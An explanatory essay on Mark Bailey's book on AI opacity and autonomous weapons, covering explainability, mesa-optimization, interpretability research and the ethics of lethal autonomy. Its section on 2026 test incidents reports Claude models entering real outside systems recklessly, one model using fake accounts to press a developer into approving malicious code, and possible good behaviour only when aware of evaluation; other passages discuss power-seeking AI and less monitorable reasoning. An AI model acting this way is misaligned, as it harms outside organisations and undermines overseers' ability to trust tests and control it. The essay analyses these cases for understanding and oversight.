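# Mark Bailey's "Unknowable Minds": its argument about AI and autonomous weapons, and its reception

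## Mark Bailey and his 2023 writing on AI risk

*Unknowable Minds: Philosophical Insights on AI and Autonomous Weapons* is a short book by Mark M. Bailey of the US National Intelligence University, published by Imprint Academic in February 2025. According to a review by Captain Ethan McGraw of the US Air Force for Air University Press, Bailey argues that people may never fully understand how artificial intelligence (AI) systems reach their decisions. Bailey also argues that machines should not decide whom to kill. He repeated this view on the US Army podcast The Convergence, in *Do Androids Dream of Electric War* (2025).

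On the podcast, Bailey described himself as an engineer by training who did a postdoc in physics and "dabbles in philosophy". He began as an active-duty Army officer developing countermeasures against biological threats, then moved to intelligence work on the spread of such technologies. After active duty he worked as a data scientist at several intelligence agencies, where he became interested in AI. He chairs the department of cyber intelligence and data science at his university, which serves the US intelligence agencies, and is still an officer in the Army Reserve. Several of the book's main ideas had already appeared in 2023 in a paper for intelligence officers, a paper on human extinction and an essay for the general public.

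The systems that worry Bailey are mostly neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function arranged in layers, each of which combines the numbers from the previous layer into new ones. Values called parameters set how much each number counts. Training adjusts these values over many examples until the network's prediction errors are small. Bailey compares this to fitting a straight line to data points. A person can say what a line's two parameters, its slope and intercept, mean, but nobody can interpret the billions of parameters a network may have in the same way.

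People cannot see why an AI system produced a given output, and Bailey argues that this opacity leads to a chain of problems. He calls our inability to give the reasons for an AI system's decision the explainability problem. It contributes to the alignment problem, the difficulty of making a system act as people intend and by their values, because behavior that nobody can explain is hard to correct. Poor alignment in turn raises the control problem, the difficulty of stopping or correcting a system when it acts against human wishes.

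The usual safeguard is human oversight. A system with a human in the loop acts only after someone approves, while a system with a human on the loop acts by itself as someone watches and can intervene. A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once switched on, so it can have a human on the loop at most.

### The Research Short of March 2023

In 2023 Bailey wrote *Understanding and Mitigating the Long-Term Risks of AI Operationalization* for "Research Shorts", his university's series of brief papers that bring academic work to intelligence officers and express only their author's opinion. He wrote that the biggest national security risk from AI lay less in technical failure than in "our claims that we fully understand how it works". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, gave much the same warning at the start of a chapter he drafted in 2006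 and published in 2008 (Yudkowsky 2006). The first half of Bailey's paper follows that chapter closely, as his notes acknowledge.

Bailey starts from what he calls anthropomorphic bias, the habit of understanding others by imagining oneself in their place. People evolved to understand one another this way, and it works because humans are so alike. In every known culture they feel joy, sadness, disgust, anger, fear and surprise, and show them with the same facial expressions. The habit misleads people when they apply it to anything that isn't human. Yudkowsky's example is the old pulp-magazine cover on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress, which wrongly assumes that a giant insect would be attracted to human women. Bailey gives two examples from the AI of the time that nobody would have predicted by imagining themselves in its place. One was an image of a grotesque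 woman, nicknamed Loab, which he attributes to the image generator DALL-E 2. The other was a chatbot running on the language model GPT-3 that, in a controlled study of its fitness for medical use, encouraged a patient to commit suicide.

Bailey then maps the possible optimizers, which he defines as processes that push towards some outcomes over others, whether or not they have minds. Natural selection, for example, has no mind but drives species towards greater fitness. Every mind is also an optimizer, but human minds fill only a tiny region of the map. Einstein and the village idiot, who seem far apart to people, are at almost the same point on it. Bailey places AI systems outside the human region and concludes that experience with people is no guide to what these systems will do. He sees this gap between AI systems and human minds as the root of the explainability problem.

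Bailey takes the map of possible minds from Yudkowsky, but it proves less than he concludes from it. A vast space of possible designs means that an AI system *need not* resemble a person, but it doesn't show how much any particular system does. A language model trained on human writing may well be closer to people than the map suggests, at least in its outputs. Bailey also leaves out a lesson that Yudkowsky drew. Nobody can predict what an arbitrary computer program will do, yet engineers build chips that multiply reliably because they pick designs they understand. Yudkowsky wanted AI builders to do the same and choose a design whose good effects they could vouch for. In fairness to Bailey, deep learning is poorly suited to this. Yudkowsky himself likened the early faith in neural networks to alchemy, and nobody picks the values of a billion parameters because they understand them.

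### Motive and mesa-optimization

Bailey then distinguishes capability from motive. A human driver who must either hit a child or crash the car can do either, and also has a motive, presumably to keep injuries low. The driver can therefore give reasons afterwards, and a jury can weigh them. Bailey argues that an AI system has no motive separable from its capability, and that learned parameters drive it without intent. He concludes that nobody can give reasons for its decision and that it cannot count as a moral agent.

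This is reasonable as a point about blame, but it shows very little about behaviour. On The Convergence, Bailey explained the difference between automated and autonomous machines by describing his coffee maker, which he can set to brew at six in the morning. The coffee maker has no motives and is reliable, so a lack of motive cannot be what makes a system unpredictable. A lack of motive does not make a system safe either. Natural selection has no intentions, and Yudkowsky says of it, "nor does it hate you, nor will it leave you alone".

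Yudkowsky agrees that separating motive from capability is a human way of dividing things, but his next point weighs against Bailey's argument. He gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, where he cannot predict any of the turns but can confidently predict that they will reach the airport. An optimizer's outcome may likewise be easier to predict than its steps. If so, not knowing the steps does not settle whether its behaviour is predictable, because that depends heavily on whether people know its target.

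Bailey writes that AI systems are mesa-optimizers, meaning optimizers inside a larger optimizing environment that drives their behaviour, and that such systems often settle into a state that suits the environment but isn't the best one. He illustrates this with a beehive. The queen lays the eggs and the workers are her daughters, which natural selection favours because the hive uses no resources on competing females. But workers can sometimes lay eggs too. These hatch into drones, males whose only role is to fertilize queens from other hives, and a worker then has an incentive to protect her own offspring over the queen's. The extra drones drain the hive's resources, so the hive does worse than it could, and this state is hard to undo because it is an equilibrium. Bailey suggests that an AI system may likewise settle into behaviour its programmers never intended.

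The term comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), who use it far more narrowly. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal algorithm, not on how it behaves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no search; its designer did the optimizing. Image classifiers generally aren't optimizers either, nor are plants, which follow rules of thumb that evolution selected. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer. A mesa-optimizer exists only when training produces a model that itself runs a search, and they treat it as an open question when this happens.

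Bailey's statement about AI systems in general is wrong by that standard. The bees are a doubtful example too, since nothing in the story shows a worker searching among plans. But Bailey can keep his practical point, that behaviour can fit the training and still miss what the programmers wanted. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that training has rewarded for reaching doors, in mazes where every door happens to be red. In a new maze, with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it may head for the red objects. A network could make that mistake out of a simple learned habit, without any inner search. Hubinger and colleagues tie the more frightening possibility, a system that competently pursues the wrong goal in new surroundings, to mesa-optimizers. To claim that a given system poses this danger, Bailey would have to show that it is a mesa-optimizer.

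### Complexity and the human overseer

In the last part of the paper, Bailey draws on Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation, who sorted scientific problems by their kind of complexity in *Science and Complexity* (1948). Simple problems, such as the motion of two bodies under gravity, have few variables. Problems of disorganized complexity have a great many. Nobody can follow every ball in a large crowd of billiard balls, for example, but statistics can still give the likely outcomes. Problems of organized complexity have a moderate number of variables connected in a structure, so averages don't capture their important features.

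Bailey puts AI in this middle class. He writes that parts of such a system can absorb one kind of shock but break under another, and that a local failure can cascade until the whole system shifts into a new state. These shifts lie far from the system's average behaviour, so methods based on typical cases miss them. Emergence is the general name for behaviour of a whole that nobody can readily predict from its parts, and Bailey returns to it in the book.

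Weaver was more hopeful than Bailey, who describes the number of variables as intractable. Seising (2012) recalls in *Warren Weaver's "science and complexity" revisited* that Weaver expected digital computers and mixed teams of specialists to solve problems of organized complexity. Bailey's evidence for placing AI among such problems is also rather thin. He says that nobody could have predicted Loab, or the chatbot's advice, from the models' parameters. That is surely true, but people seldom try to predict a model's behaviour that way. They run it many times and count how often each behaviour occurs. His argument is stronger for rare failures, which this method can miss. Tests on ordinary inputs are a poor guide to behaviour on rare ones, and in intelligence work or war a rare failure may kill people.

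In March 2023 Bailey thought existing controls could still cope, because most AI applications did a single task and a person could check the result, but he did not expect this to last. As agencies add AI at several levels, some systems will act on the outputs of others, and decisions will come too fast for anyone to approve or interrupt them. Keeping a human in or on the loop then becomes "unsustainable", and he calls for international norms that would severely restrict lethal autonomous weapons, a case he develops in the book. He gives no figures for the speed or the number of systems, so the loss of oversight is a forecast. It is also the strongest part of the paper, because it doesn't depend on the weaker steps that lead up to it: even a perfectly transparent system, with or without motives, could act too fast for a person to supervise.

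### AI as a second species

In May 2023, Bailey suggested that AI could be the "Great Filter", an idea the economist Robin Hanson proposed to explain why we see no other civilizations in the sky. Hanson argued that some step on the way to spacefaring life must be extremely unlikely, and that it may still lie ahead of humanity. *Could AI be the Great Filter?* (Bailey, 2023) takes its argument from the AI researcher Richard Ngo. It treats advanced AI as a second intelligent species on Earth and draws a comparison with the Neanderthals, who died out after sharing the planet with modern humans. Bailey answers the objection that machines lack the evolved urge to conquer by citing two theses of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The first is that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. The second is that a great many final goals make it useful to survive, gather resources and improve oneself,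 which leads to competition.

This is hard to reconcile with the Research Short. In March Bailey wrote that AI systems had no intent, but by May he was writing that they were acquiring "agentic goals" that could diverge from their designers' objectives. Later work is divided on the idea as an answer to Hanson's puzzle. Garrett (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, develops a similar hypothesis, while *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) objects that a civilization that survived its own AI would have good reasons to send out at least quiet probes.

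### The essay on trust and two replies

In September 2023 Bailey made his case in an essay for The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. Route Fifty reprinted it as *Why humans can’t trust AI* (2023), and Scientific American reprinted it as *How Can We Trust AI If We Don’t Know How It Works*. Bailey argues that trust depends on anticipating what others will do and expecting them to follow shared norms. He says AI meets neither condition. Its parameters obscure the reasons for its outputs. Its picture of the world is "largely static", fixed by its training data, so unlike people, it does not adjust to how others see it.

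Bailey again uses the example of a self-driving car, this time with the reader as passenger. A child runs into the road, and the car must either hit the child or swerve and perhaps injure the people inside. A human driver would also find this hard but could explain the choice afterwards, and that explanation, shaped by shared norms, supports trust. Nobody can inspect the car's workings and find the reason for its choice. The software might even select hitting the child as the best option, though most drivers would instinctively avoid doing so.

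Bailey's example of the self-driving car does not support his whole argument. Explaining a crash afterward is different from predicting it, but Bailey moves directly from the claim that we can't explain a car's decisions to the claim that we can't predict them. Passengers could use a car's record to learn what to expect of it, without understanding its parameters. His complaint that AI is static, which was about the systems of 2023, even weakens his case, because a system that never changes should be easier to predict than one that does. The half of his argument about shared norms is stronger, because a good record in ordinary traffic does not show what a car will do when values conflict.

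Bailey also overstates the existing safeguard. He writes that the US Department of Defense requires a human in or on the loop for all AI decision-making. But the passage that The Convergence quotes from the department's directive on autonomous weapons only calls for designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Bailey ends the essay more hopefully than he would end the book, wishing that further research might make AI worthy of trust.

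Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher on online learning, answered with a parody, *Why humans can't trust humans*, which repeats Bailey's essay almost word for word with "human" in place of "AI". The argument still works uncomfortably often. Brains also have an enormous number of connections that nobody can inspect to find a person's reasons, and Downes replaces the human in the loop with the checks and balances of government. The passage he changes most is about a driver who explains a choice. Bailey says the explanation supports trust, while Downes calls it a rationalization that supports trust "falsely". The parody raises the serious objection that if opacity rules out trust, it also rules out trusting people, which we do all the time.

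Philosophers had been arguing over this for some time, citing evidence from psychology. In experiments on "choice blindness", Petter Johansson and his colleagues asked people to pick the more attractive of two faces, then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Most people did not notice the switch and sincerely explained why they had chosen that face. Some philosophers conclude that human decisions are as opaque as those of a neural network, and that it is unfair to hold the machine to a higher standard.

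*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022), published in the 2023 volume of *AI and Ethics*, disputes that conclusion. The philosopher Uwe Peters finished the paper a year before Bailey's essay came out, so he was not replying to Bailey or Downes. He accepts that people invent reasons, but argues that a reason that was false at first can become true, because people who give a reason commit themselves to acting on it, and others complain if they don't. In follow-up experiments, participants kept choosing the face they had defended. In another study, people justified a political opinion that they had mistaken for their own, and many still held it a week later.

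Software that explains another AI system's outputs does not make that system follow the explanation. Peters imagines a system that uses ethnicity to predict whether prisoners will reoffend. Because ethnicity and age are correlated, the explaining software wrongly gives age as the reason, and its explanation stays false until a programmer steps in. A human official who cited age would tend to start deciding by age.

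Peters claims only that human decisions are *sometimes* more transparent than those of AI. He knows of no experiment that directly compares the two kinds of explanation, and he allows that AI may turn out to be more trustworthy overall. Still, his argument is a better answer to Downes than anything in Bailey's essay, because Peters explains how people make themselves predictable to each other and why the AI systems of 2022 did not. His argument is least helpful in the case of the car, because a driver has perhaps a second to swerve and reasons given in court cannot guide that decision. Peters does argue that experts' quick intuitions often grow out of norms they once learned slowly and under other people's criticism, as with doctors and judges. It is less clear whether this is also true of a frightened driver.

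## What the book says about the opacity of AI

The book has six chapters. According to McGraw's review for Air University Press, the early ones explain to newcomers how AI systems work. Later chapters turn to national security, and the book ends with proposals for cooperation instead of an arms race. Chapter 1 introduces Project Titan Mind, a fictional AI system guarding a nation's security, which Bailey uses as an example throughout. Chapter 2, "Honeybees, Complexity, and the Philosophy of Emergence", returns to the bees he discussed in his 2023 paper.

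Nancy Kauffman, who reviewed the book for the Military Writers Society of America in April 2025, quotes Bailey's aim of explaining AI and its risks to non-specialists "from a complex system perspective". She mentions the book's extensive endnotes and bibliography, but neither reviewer names a philosopher whom Bailey cites. The closest connection to a philosopher that Bailey himself has described is with Susan Schneider, a philosopher of mind who writes with him about consciousness. When both were guests on Tam Hunt's 2025 podcast episode *The Coming Collision of Consciousness and Technology*, Bailey said that the book's distributed AI problem, the uncertainty that builds up when many AI systems interact, is Schneider's idea of a "global brain" applied to the battlefield.

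McGraw quotes a passage about Titan Mind, a fictional AI that responded to a simulated attack and, "unburdened by historical precedents or human tendencies toward revenge, acted unpredictably". A story cannot show how real systems behave, and lacking a desire for revenge does not make a machine unpredictable. Bailey's coffee maker lacks it too, and is predictable. Such a machine would surprise only people who expected it to react as a person would, and only until they learned otherwise. Bailey needs the stronger claim that even the machine's designers could not learn what to expect.

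### From a line to a network

Bailey's argument for this is his comparison with a straight line. On Hunt's podcast he called AI an "interpolation machine", meaning that it fills in values between the data points it has seen. A line does this too. Suppose someone hangs weights from a spring, which is 12 centimetres long with 1 kilogram on it and 16 centimetres long with 3 kilograms. The line through these two points has a slope of 2 and an intercept of 10:

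length = 10 + 2 × weight

Both parameters have a physical meaning. The intercept is the length of the spring with no weight on it, and the slope is how far each kilogram stretches it. The line gives 14 centimetres for 2 kilograms, which is probably right, but the 110 centimetres it gives for 50 kilograms is probably wrong. Anyone who knows what the slope means can see why, because a spring stretches by the same amount per kilogram only up to a point.

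Nobody can reason from a network's billions of parameters as they can from the stiffness of a spring, and Bailey concludes that deep learning models are "inherently inscrutable", though he does not extend this claim to all AI. The comparison explains rather well why people struggle to foresee where a network will go wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

The comparison also conflates two complaints, that a network has too many parameters and that its parameters have no meaning. Søgaard separates them in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (2024). He calls a network inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input, and training-opaque if they cannot say how its parameters came from its training data.

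Søgaard then considers five properties that most deep networks share. The networks are large, they pass on continuous values, they are nonlinear, their parameters have no defined meaning, and they learn from small batches of data in sequence. To test each property, he adds it to a simple model that people already understand and asks whether the model becomes opaque. His simple models include a short decision tree, which is a set of if-then rules, and a small Naive Bayes classifier, which combines a separate probability for each feature of the input.

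By this test, size is enough to make a model inference-opaque. When a classifier sorts film reviews, its verdict on a short review can be explained by four positive words outweighing two negative ones. If a review contains thousands of each, nobody can hold the explanation in mind, even though every parameter still has a plain meaning. Parameters that lack a plain meaning don't by themselves make a model inference-opaque. People often combine variables, as when they multiply volume by density to get mass, and a small model that does the same remains readable. Søgaard doesn't prove that size is the only cause, but he found no small inference-opaque model in the literature.

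If Søgaard is right, Bailey's line is easy to follow mainly because it has only two parameters. Whether the parameters were meaningful would make little difference, since two would be easy to trace and a billion hard either way. This matters for the book because size is a matter of degree and can be reduced. Engineers can train a small model to imitate a large one, with some loss of accuracy. They have also removed 95% of the parameters from some networks with only small drops in performance. But a network of a million parameters would still have 50,000 left, so Søgaard does not think this solves the problem.

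Training-opacity, by contrast, arises because a network's final parameters can depend on the order in which it saw its data, and engineers usually don't record that order, though they could. Even a model with two parameters can be training-opaque for this reason. Søgaard even says that networks are less opaque than people, because engineers could in theory print out every step of a network's computation. Nobody can do this for a doctor who has met several patients with both sleep apnoea and bushy eyebrows, and who may now be basing the diagnosis on the eyebrows.

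### The chain from complexity to control

Bailey told Hunt that the book uses models of complexity to argue that explainability isn't "necessarily solvable". The alignment and control problems follow from this first step in his argument. Kauffman reports the step more strongly, as the claim that it is impossible to know how advanced autonomous AI will make decisions. In McGraw's account, Bailey says only that people may never fully understand such AI.

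In March 2023, Bailey asked the intelligence agencies to make sure AI decisions were explainable before deploying any system. If explainability has no solution, no neural network can meet that condition, and the advice amounts to a ban on deploying them. The book sets a milder condition in a sentence McGraw quotes from page 84, that people must first understand "the nature of AI unpredictability" before they integrate AI broadly into warfare. A military might manage that by learning where its systems tend to fail, even if it couldn't explain any of their decisions.

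Bailey thinks opaque systems can be useful. He told Hunt that he uses GPT all the time to rephrase his writing and look for sources, because a user who knows the subject can spot nonsense and ignore it. The book is about what he calls critical systems, where a failure could kill people, bring down a power grid or lead to geopolitical collapse.

Bailey's argument depends on three claims that are easy to confuse. The first, which is widely accepted, is that nobody now knows the full mechanism behind a large network's outputs. The second is that nobody can predict the network's behaviour. The third, which is much bolder, is that nobody will ever be able to know how it works.

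Emergence of the kind in Bailey's bee example makes a system hard to predict, but not impossible to explain. Few people would guess from watching one worker bee that egg-laying workers could harm a whole hive, yet Bailey explains how it happens in a paragraph. Conversely, Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that soldiers can reliably predict what an AI system will do without a full explanation of it.

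Opacity is also partly a choice. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), a paper about organisations that make decisions by algorithm, points out that the decision-makers choose the algorithm and that opaque and explainable models often differ little in performance. Decision-makers can also usefully disclose an opaque model's objective or training data. The paper warns against taking claims of technical opacity at face value, because opacity can help an organisation avoid accountability. This warning is relevant to weapons, since a ministry could cite an "unknowable" machine as an excuse. The paper's argument probably applies less to tasks such as recognising objects in images, where simple models have long done much worse than neural networks.

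### Whether anyone could ever know

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) defends the boldest claim, that some decisions of superintelligent systems will never be explainable, even in principle. An explanation of a decision based on billions of factors must either simplify and lose accuracy or include every factor and become incomprehensible to a human reader.

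Yampolskiy illustrates the problem with simplifying using a decision based on 100 features. If the two most heavily weighted features count against a loan applicant by 3 and 2 points, and each of the other 98 counts in the applicant's favour by 0.1 points, the total is 5 points against and 9.8 in favour, so the applicant gets the loan. Someone who looked only at the top two features would have expected a refusal.

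He also cites a result from data compression theory that no method can shorten every sequence without losing information. For example, there are eight sequences of three binary digits but only four of two, so no code can give every three-digit sequence its own two-digit abbreviation. The same holds for sequences of any length.

This is sound mathematics, but it doesn't show that any particular network is hard to summarize. A sequence of a thousand ones is easy to abbreviate, and the networks that kept working after losing 19 of every 20 parameters evidently had many they didn't need. An explanation also needs only the information relevant to the question. A court asking whether a system relied on ethnicity doesn't need the other billion details, provided the answer it gets is true. Yampolskiy's argument therefore rules out a complete and readable explanation of every decision, but it doesn't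 establish how many particular questions people can answer. It is also about superintelligent systems acting in unfamiliar domains, which are quite different from a drone that classifies vehicles.

Bailey discusses opacity again in a later paper, whose abstract appears on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers. He writes that existing work on explainability treats opacity as a technical obstacle that more data, computing power or better methods could in principle overcome. He challenges this view by distinguishing "weak inexplainability", where explanations are possible. Strong inexplainability must then cover cases where there is no explanation to find, however good the methods become.

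The book's argument needed the distinction between weak and strong opacity, but the distinction does not show which kind real networks have. The example of the line and the billion parameters establishes only weak opacity. It shows that a network is too big for a person to take in, though everything in it can still be examined. To establish strong opacity, Bailey would have to find something about a network's behaviour that no summary could capture, even for someone with unlimited time and a full record of its training.

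*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) is closer to Bailey's view. It distinguishes opacity in practice from opacity in principle, where perhaps no human, including the system's developers, can understand the system. It argues that virtually all machine-learning systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways in core aspects of their training and functioning. One of its reasons is that such systems form their own models of the patterns in their data. Søgaard's test counts against this reason, because small models also learn their parameters from data, and people can read those perfectly well. The remaining reason is the sheer number of connections, which the paper itself counts as an obstacle in practice.

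### What researchers can read inside a network

If the question of principle is open, the state of interpretability research is the best evidence of what people can know for now. Interpretability researchers try to work out what goes on inside a network, and the most ambitious hoped to describe completely how its components produce its behaviour.

Two leading teams have moved away from that goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their Google DeepMind team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring whether its methods helped. Neel Nanda said in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that the team had spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which are meant to break a network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. He didn't think he had learned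 much in the first half of that year. In another case, a simple method worked. It took the difference between a model's internal activity on two prompts and subtracted it.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that the team now favoured work likely to improve safety within 18 months. Lindsey added that translating a model's internal activity into text was proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

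One of these tools, the Jacobian lens, gives a partial reading of a model by identifying the concepts it represents in its middle layers. If someone asks a model which language people speak in the country where Mount Fuji stands, the model may have to represent "Japan" on the way to "Japanese" without ever writing "Japan". The lens is meant to reveal such hidden steps. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved it in October, in *Circuits Updates*.

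A Jacobian is a table of slopes that shows how much each output would change if each input changed slightly. The original lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts, but some positions add so much noise that they spoil the average. The new version sorts the model's activity into clusters, fits a table to each and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. The result is a single linear map for each layer, so researchers read part of a huge network with a many-dimensional version of Bailey's straight line. In the researchers' tests, the new version revealed intermediate steps more reliably than the original, though they ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

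This evidence supports Bailey's view of current AI. Even the people best placed to explain neural networks cannot fully explain them, and in one respect the task is getting harder. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people something to check. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

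The step from explainability to alignment also has some support here. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", so that efforts to shape Claude's character may change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Engineers who understood what the training had changed could better tell where it would work.

The evidence gives much weaker support to the idea that nobody could ever explain a network. Both teams gave up an ambitious plan partly because they saw more urgent uses for their time, and neither proved that the plan was hopeless. Meanwhile, they are learning to answer limited questions, and many practical decisions require only those answers.

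### The test incidents of 2026

Several break-ins by AI models in 2026 let investigators see how much they could explain afterwards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models entered the real computer systems of outside organisations during security tests built by a single external partner. According to the test instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them online.

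Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 test records. In August it found a fourth, from January 2026, among records that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

The company concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to conceal this. Nine days earlier, in *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026), it had attributed that year's incidents to motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task, two alignment failures it had already described in reports on earlier models.

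This account explains, in terms a jury could follow, why a machine acted as it did, which Bailey thought nobody could do. Investigators reached it without a complete account of the parameters. The explanation is partial, and it came late. Anthropic knew of both tendencies before the incidents but did not foresee the break-ins, and the January case went unnoticed for about seven months.

The incidents are weaker evidence for the last step of Bailey's argument, that poor alignment leads to loss of control, because Anthropic also blamed a failure of operational security. A correctly configured network would have kept the models out of other people's systems, whatever they were inclined to do and whether or not anyone could explain it.

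A separate incident in Britain supports his argument better. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one episode in which the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

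Anthropic and the institute agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. XenoSpectrum reports that they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. Improved training should also make the models behave better in ordinary use, but if they behaved well because they were aware of the test, their results are weak evidence of what they will do elsewhere. Wood's soldiers, who learn what to expect from a system by watching it, would see the same good record in either case. In this case Bailey is right that prediction depends on explanation, because nobody can tell how far to trust the record without knowing what produced it.

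## What the book says about autonomous weapons

Bailey objects to a machine deciding whether a person lives or dies, but he accepts some other military uses of AI. On The Convergence, he was happy for analysts to sort large quantities of data with it, as long as someone checks the results. He has given several reasons for his objection over the years, and only one depends on people's limited knowledge of the machine.

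### Automated and autonomous weapons

Bailey's objection covers autonomous weapons but not automated ones. His coffee maker is automated, so it will never predict that he'll sleep in and wait until seven. An autonomous system has a range of possible behaviours, which makes it harder to predict. His military example of automation is a gun pointed at a "kill box", an area where a commander has ordered that anything that appears be shot. Bailey says the gun only responds to something being there, and its part in the decision has no moral weight because the commander made it.

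Bailey draws the line between automated and autonomous weapons in an odd place. The gun's response is predictable, but nobody can predict whom it will shoot, since it fires at a lost child as readily as at a soldier. A weapon that could recognize the child and hold its fire would count as autonomous, and therefore as more troubling. Most states have banned anti-personnel landmines, which work much like the gun, without having to suppose that mines make decisions. Bailey's distinction may help to settle who is to blame for a death, but it doesn't show that the automated weapon is acceptable.

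The Pentagon uses a different definition. Under its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the only test is whether an activated weapon can select and engage targets by itself. Boyd, Conn and Trabucco (2025) point out in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence to Modern Weaponry* that some old weapons without any modern AI meet this definition, including the Patriot air defence system and the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects ships. These weapons caused little global concern even when they made catastrophic mistakes, as in 2003, when Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American jet over Iraq.

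Boyd and colleagues attribute the difference to the software, saying that traditional programs always give the same output for the same input and AI does not. But an image classifier with fixed parameters will normally label the same picture the same way every time. Its labels become harder to predict when pictures are unlike those in its training data. The difference between Bailey's two kinds of weapon is therefore a matter of degree, and depends on how much of the weapon's behaviour its users can foresee.

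### Unpredictability and dignity

Bailey's first objection to letting machines kill is that nobody can predict their behavior well enough. Armed forces buy equipment assuming it will perform the same way in the same conditions, and he thinks AI can't be relied on to do so. The laws of war strengthen this objection because, according to *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), they require commanders to reasonably foresee a weapon's effects, though they don't require the weapon to have intentions. It also notes that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, and that an AI system can at least record which options it rejected.

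Leveringhaus (2022) surveys three well-known ethical arguments against autonomous weapons and finds that some of them fail to distinguish these weapons from older ones. He too concludes that autonomous weapons are *currently* problematic because they are unpredictable. This objection would mostly disappear if AI became fully explainable, and good testing in a narrow setting might answer much of it sooner. Bailey and a student have worked on a similar idea, a scale of technical readiness on which an AI system can move back a stage when the context changes.

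His second objection is based on human dignity. He appeals to Kant, who held that people are valuable in themselves, and argues that a machine cannot appreciate a person's humanity. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) explains that, for Kant, only rational agents have dignity, while everything else may have a price. This objection would still hold if a machine's workings could be explained, because the explanation would not make the machine able to appreciate its victims' humanity.

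The dignity argument has a different weakness. Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, argues that merely asserting a threat to dignity begs the question, and that the claim needs independent support. An artillery shell cannot appreciate anyone's humanity either, and its crew may never see the people it kills. Someone may have weighed the killing before the crew fired, but a commander who launches an autonomous weapon may have done the same. If dignity requires more than that, the kill box violates it too, because nobody considers the individual who walks in.

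Bailey could answer that the commander knows what the gun will do, but then his argument would again rest on predictability. In *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, Haiden (2025) tries to explain what is special about the machine by its lack of consciousness. That distinguishes a robot from a soldier, but not from a landmine.

### Restraint and Arkin's reply

Bailey's third objection is that a machine would not be psychologically harmed by killing. He says he is not a combat veteran, but he believes the harm people suffer from taking a life restrains some of the brutality of war. Making the machine perfectly transparent would not give it that restraint, so explainability does not resolve this objection either.

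The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the strongest case on the other side in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). Soldiers can show restraint in war, but they also feel fear and anger. Arkin cited a US Army survey from Iraq in which about one in ten soldiers and marines admitted mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property, and fewer than half agreed that they owed civilians dignity and respect. A robot has no life to protect, so it can wait until it is sure of its target. Bailey's fictional Titan Mind has no urge for revenge, which Bailey presents as a source of surprises but Arkin would consider an advantage.

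Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a program that checks any attack suggested by the weapon's other software before the weapon can fire. It compares the attack with rules drawn from the laws of war and the orders for the mission. It blocks the attack if any rule forbids it, and allows it only if the mission also requires it. It then looks for the way of attacking that does the least harm to civilians. One of Arkin's test cases came from 2006, when a US drone filmed a group of Taliban fighters at a funeral and American forces held their fire because the fighters were in a cemetery. A governor with a rule against attacking people in cemeteries would also block the attack. Arkin claimed only that such machines could eventually behave better than soldiers, and wanted them kept off the battlefield until they did.

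Critics such as the roboticist Noel Sharkey answered that robots can't reliably tell civilians from fighters, and that the law has no definition of a civilian precise enough to program. Bailey made the first point himself in 2023. The book also raises proportionality, according to McGraw's review for Air University Press. The law forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and there is no common unit for measuring the two. Schieman (2022), writing about machines that would obey the law, quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky: "we're least aware of what our minds do best". For example, a soldier may recognize at a glance that a man is surrendering but be unable to explain how.

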